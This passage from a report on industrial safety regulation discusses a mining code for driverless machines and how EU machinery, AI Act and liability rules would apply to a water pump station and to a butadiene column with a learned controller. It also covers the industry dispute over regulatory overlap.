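The code relies mainly on keeping people and driverless machines apart. The company that operates the mine marks out the area where the machines work, controls who may enter, and makes sure that anyone who does is trained and that the control system can detect their vehicle. It also has to identify the hazards before the machines start, define who is in charge of the area, manage changes to roads and software, and plan for emergencies and lost communications. Suppliers have to design safe equipment and pass on what they know about its limits.

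A mine's binding duties come from the state's work health and safety law, not from a code of this kind. The mine may depart from the code if its own method is at least as safe. In a prosecution, however, a court can use the code as evidence of what the mine could reasonably have done.

The law also requires mines to report deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous events to the regulator, including some events that hurt nobody. This is presumably why the public knows about the two trucks that drove forward as operators tried to board them. Few other industries with unattended machines produce a comparable public record of near misses.

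The code relies on zones, which protect people only as long as the map of the mine is accurate. The collision with the water cart at an unmarked junction shows this weakness.

### A pump station and a distillation column

Two imaginary plants in the European Union show how these rules combine. One is an unattended drinking-water pump station that a PLC runs by fixed rules. The other is a butadiene column like the one at Yokkaichi. It has a learned controller, which moves two valves to save steam, and a separate trip.

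| Who | Pump station with fixed rules | Column with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | Certifies the pump set under the Machinery Regulation | Certifies the vessel and its safety devices under pressure-equipment law |
| Supplier of the controller | Meets the contract and any machinery rules, with no AI Act duties | Has high-risk duties only if the controller counts as a safety component of a regulated product |
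| Plant operator | Assesses the risks to workers and the public, maintains the station, protects it from cyber attack | Does the same, and has to show how it prevents major accidents if it stores enough butadiene |
| Whoever tests the trip | Needs a SIL only if the hazard analysis calls for one | Follows IEC 61511 as good practice, including proof tests |
| Person on watch | No fixed number or response time | No fixed number or response time |

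The AI Act doesn't apply to the pump station, because its PLC follows fixed rules written by people, which are not AI under the Commission's guidelines. If an overflow would only wet a field, the operator may not need a safety function with a SIL. If the utility replaced the PLC's rules with a learned controller whose failure could endanger people, the Act's high-risk duties for water supply would apply from December 2027.

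For the column, the outcome depends on the definition of a safety component. The controller has no safety function, because its purpose is to save steam, but its failure might still endanger people. The owner would argue that the trip prevents this, but a trip that fails once in 200 demands leaves some danger, and the definition sets no standard for the other barriers.

Even a dangerous controller might not be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. Annex III covers supplies of water and gas but not chemical plants, so a controller in a chemical plant can count as high-risk only through a product law. If the owner treats it as part of the plant's general control system rather than part of a certified product, the Act's human oversight rule may never apply, although a butadiene leak could kill more people than a failed water pump. The law on major accidents still imposes duties on the operator,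 whether or not the controller uses AI.

These rules omit several things found to be important in earlier sections. They do not specify how many hours a learned controller must run under supervision before it may run alone, or how long operators must practise manual control. They also do not require the owner to publish how often operators overrode the controller or how often the trip activated.

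After an accident, it can be hard to decide whether the operator or the maker is responsible. The operator is responsible for running the plant safely, including any alarm it ignored or test it skipped. The maker is responsible for defects. An EU directive that covers products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its supplier without proving negligence. The directive does not cover damage to a company's own plant, so the owner has to rely on its contract for that. If the supplier trained the controller on the operator's records and the operator later changed the valve limits, each can blame the other. CISA and its partners advise settling these responsibilities before the system starts.

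### The dispute over how much to regulate

Manufacturers object mainly to doing the same work twice. EUROGIP gives the example of an anti-collision device or a camera that detects people, which would have come under both the machinery rules and the AI Act. A small company might have had to learn two sets of terms and pay for two assessments of one function. Germany's machinery association, the VDMA, campaigned to have machinery removed from the main part of the AI Act. The European Union acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

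The Omnibus's own preamble weakens part of this complaint. It points out that the AI Act already let manufacturers include AI checks in their existing risk and quality procedures, and says that the Act covered risks specific to AI without duplicating product law. Companies could therefore have avoided some of the feared double work, though perhaps only if they had lawyers who knew how to combine the procedures.

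People who want stricter rules can point out that learned safety components may go on sale from January 2027 while the AI requirements for machinery and the standard that assessors need are both still unfinished. EUROGIP says the Omnibus aims to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. Suppliers also hold most of the evidence on how learned controllers perform, so outside assessors have little to check suppliers' claims against.

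Moving the machinery rules into one law should barely reduce safety if the Commission keeps their substance. Neither that move nor stricter duties would solve the harder problem, which is that assessors have no method for class III technology. For now, a regulator could forbid such technology in safety functions, as some standards already do, and require owners who use it elsewhere to report running hours, manual overrides and trips. Mines in Western Australia already have to report some of their near misses, and a chemical plant's control system already records most of the data that owners would have to report.
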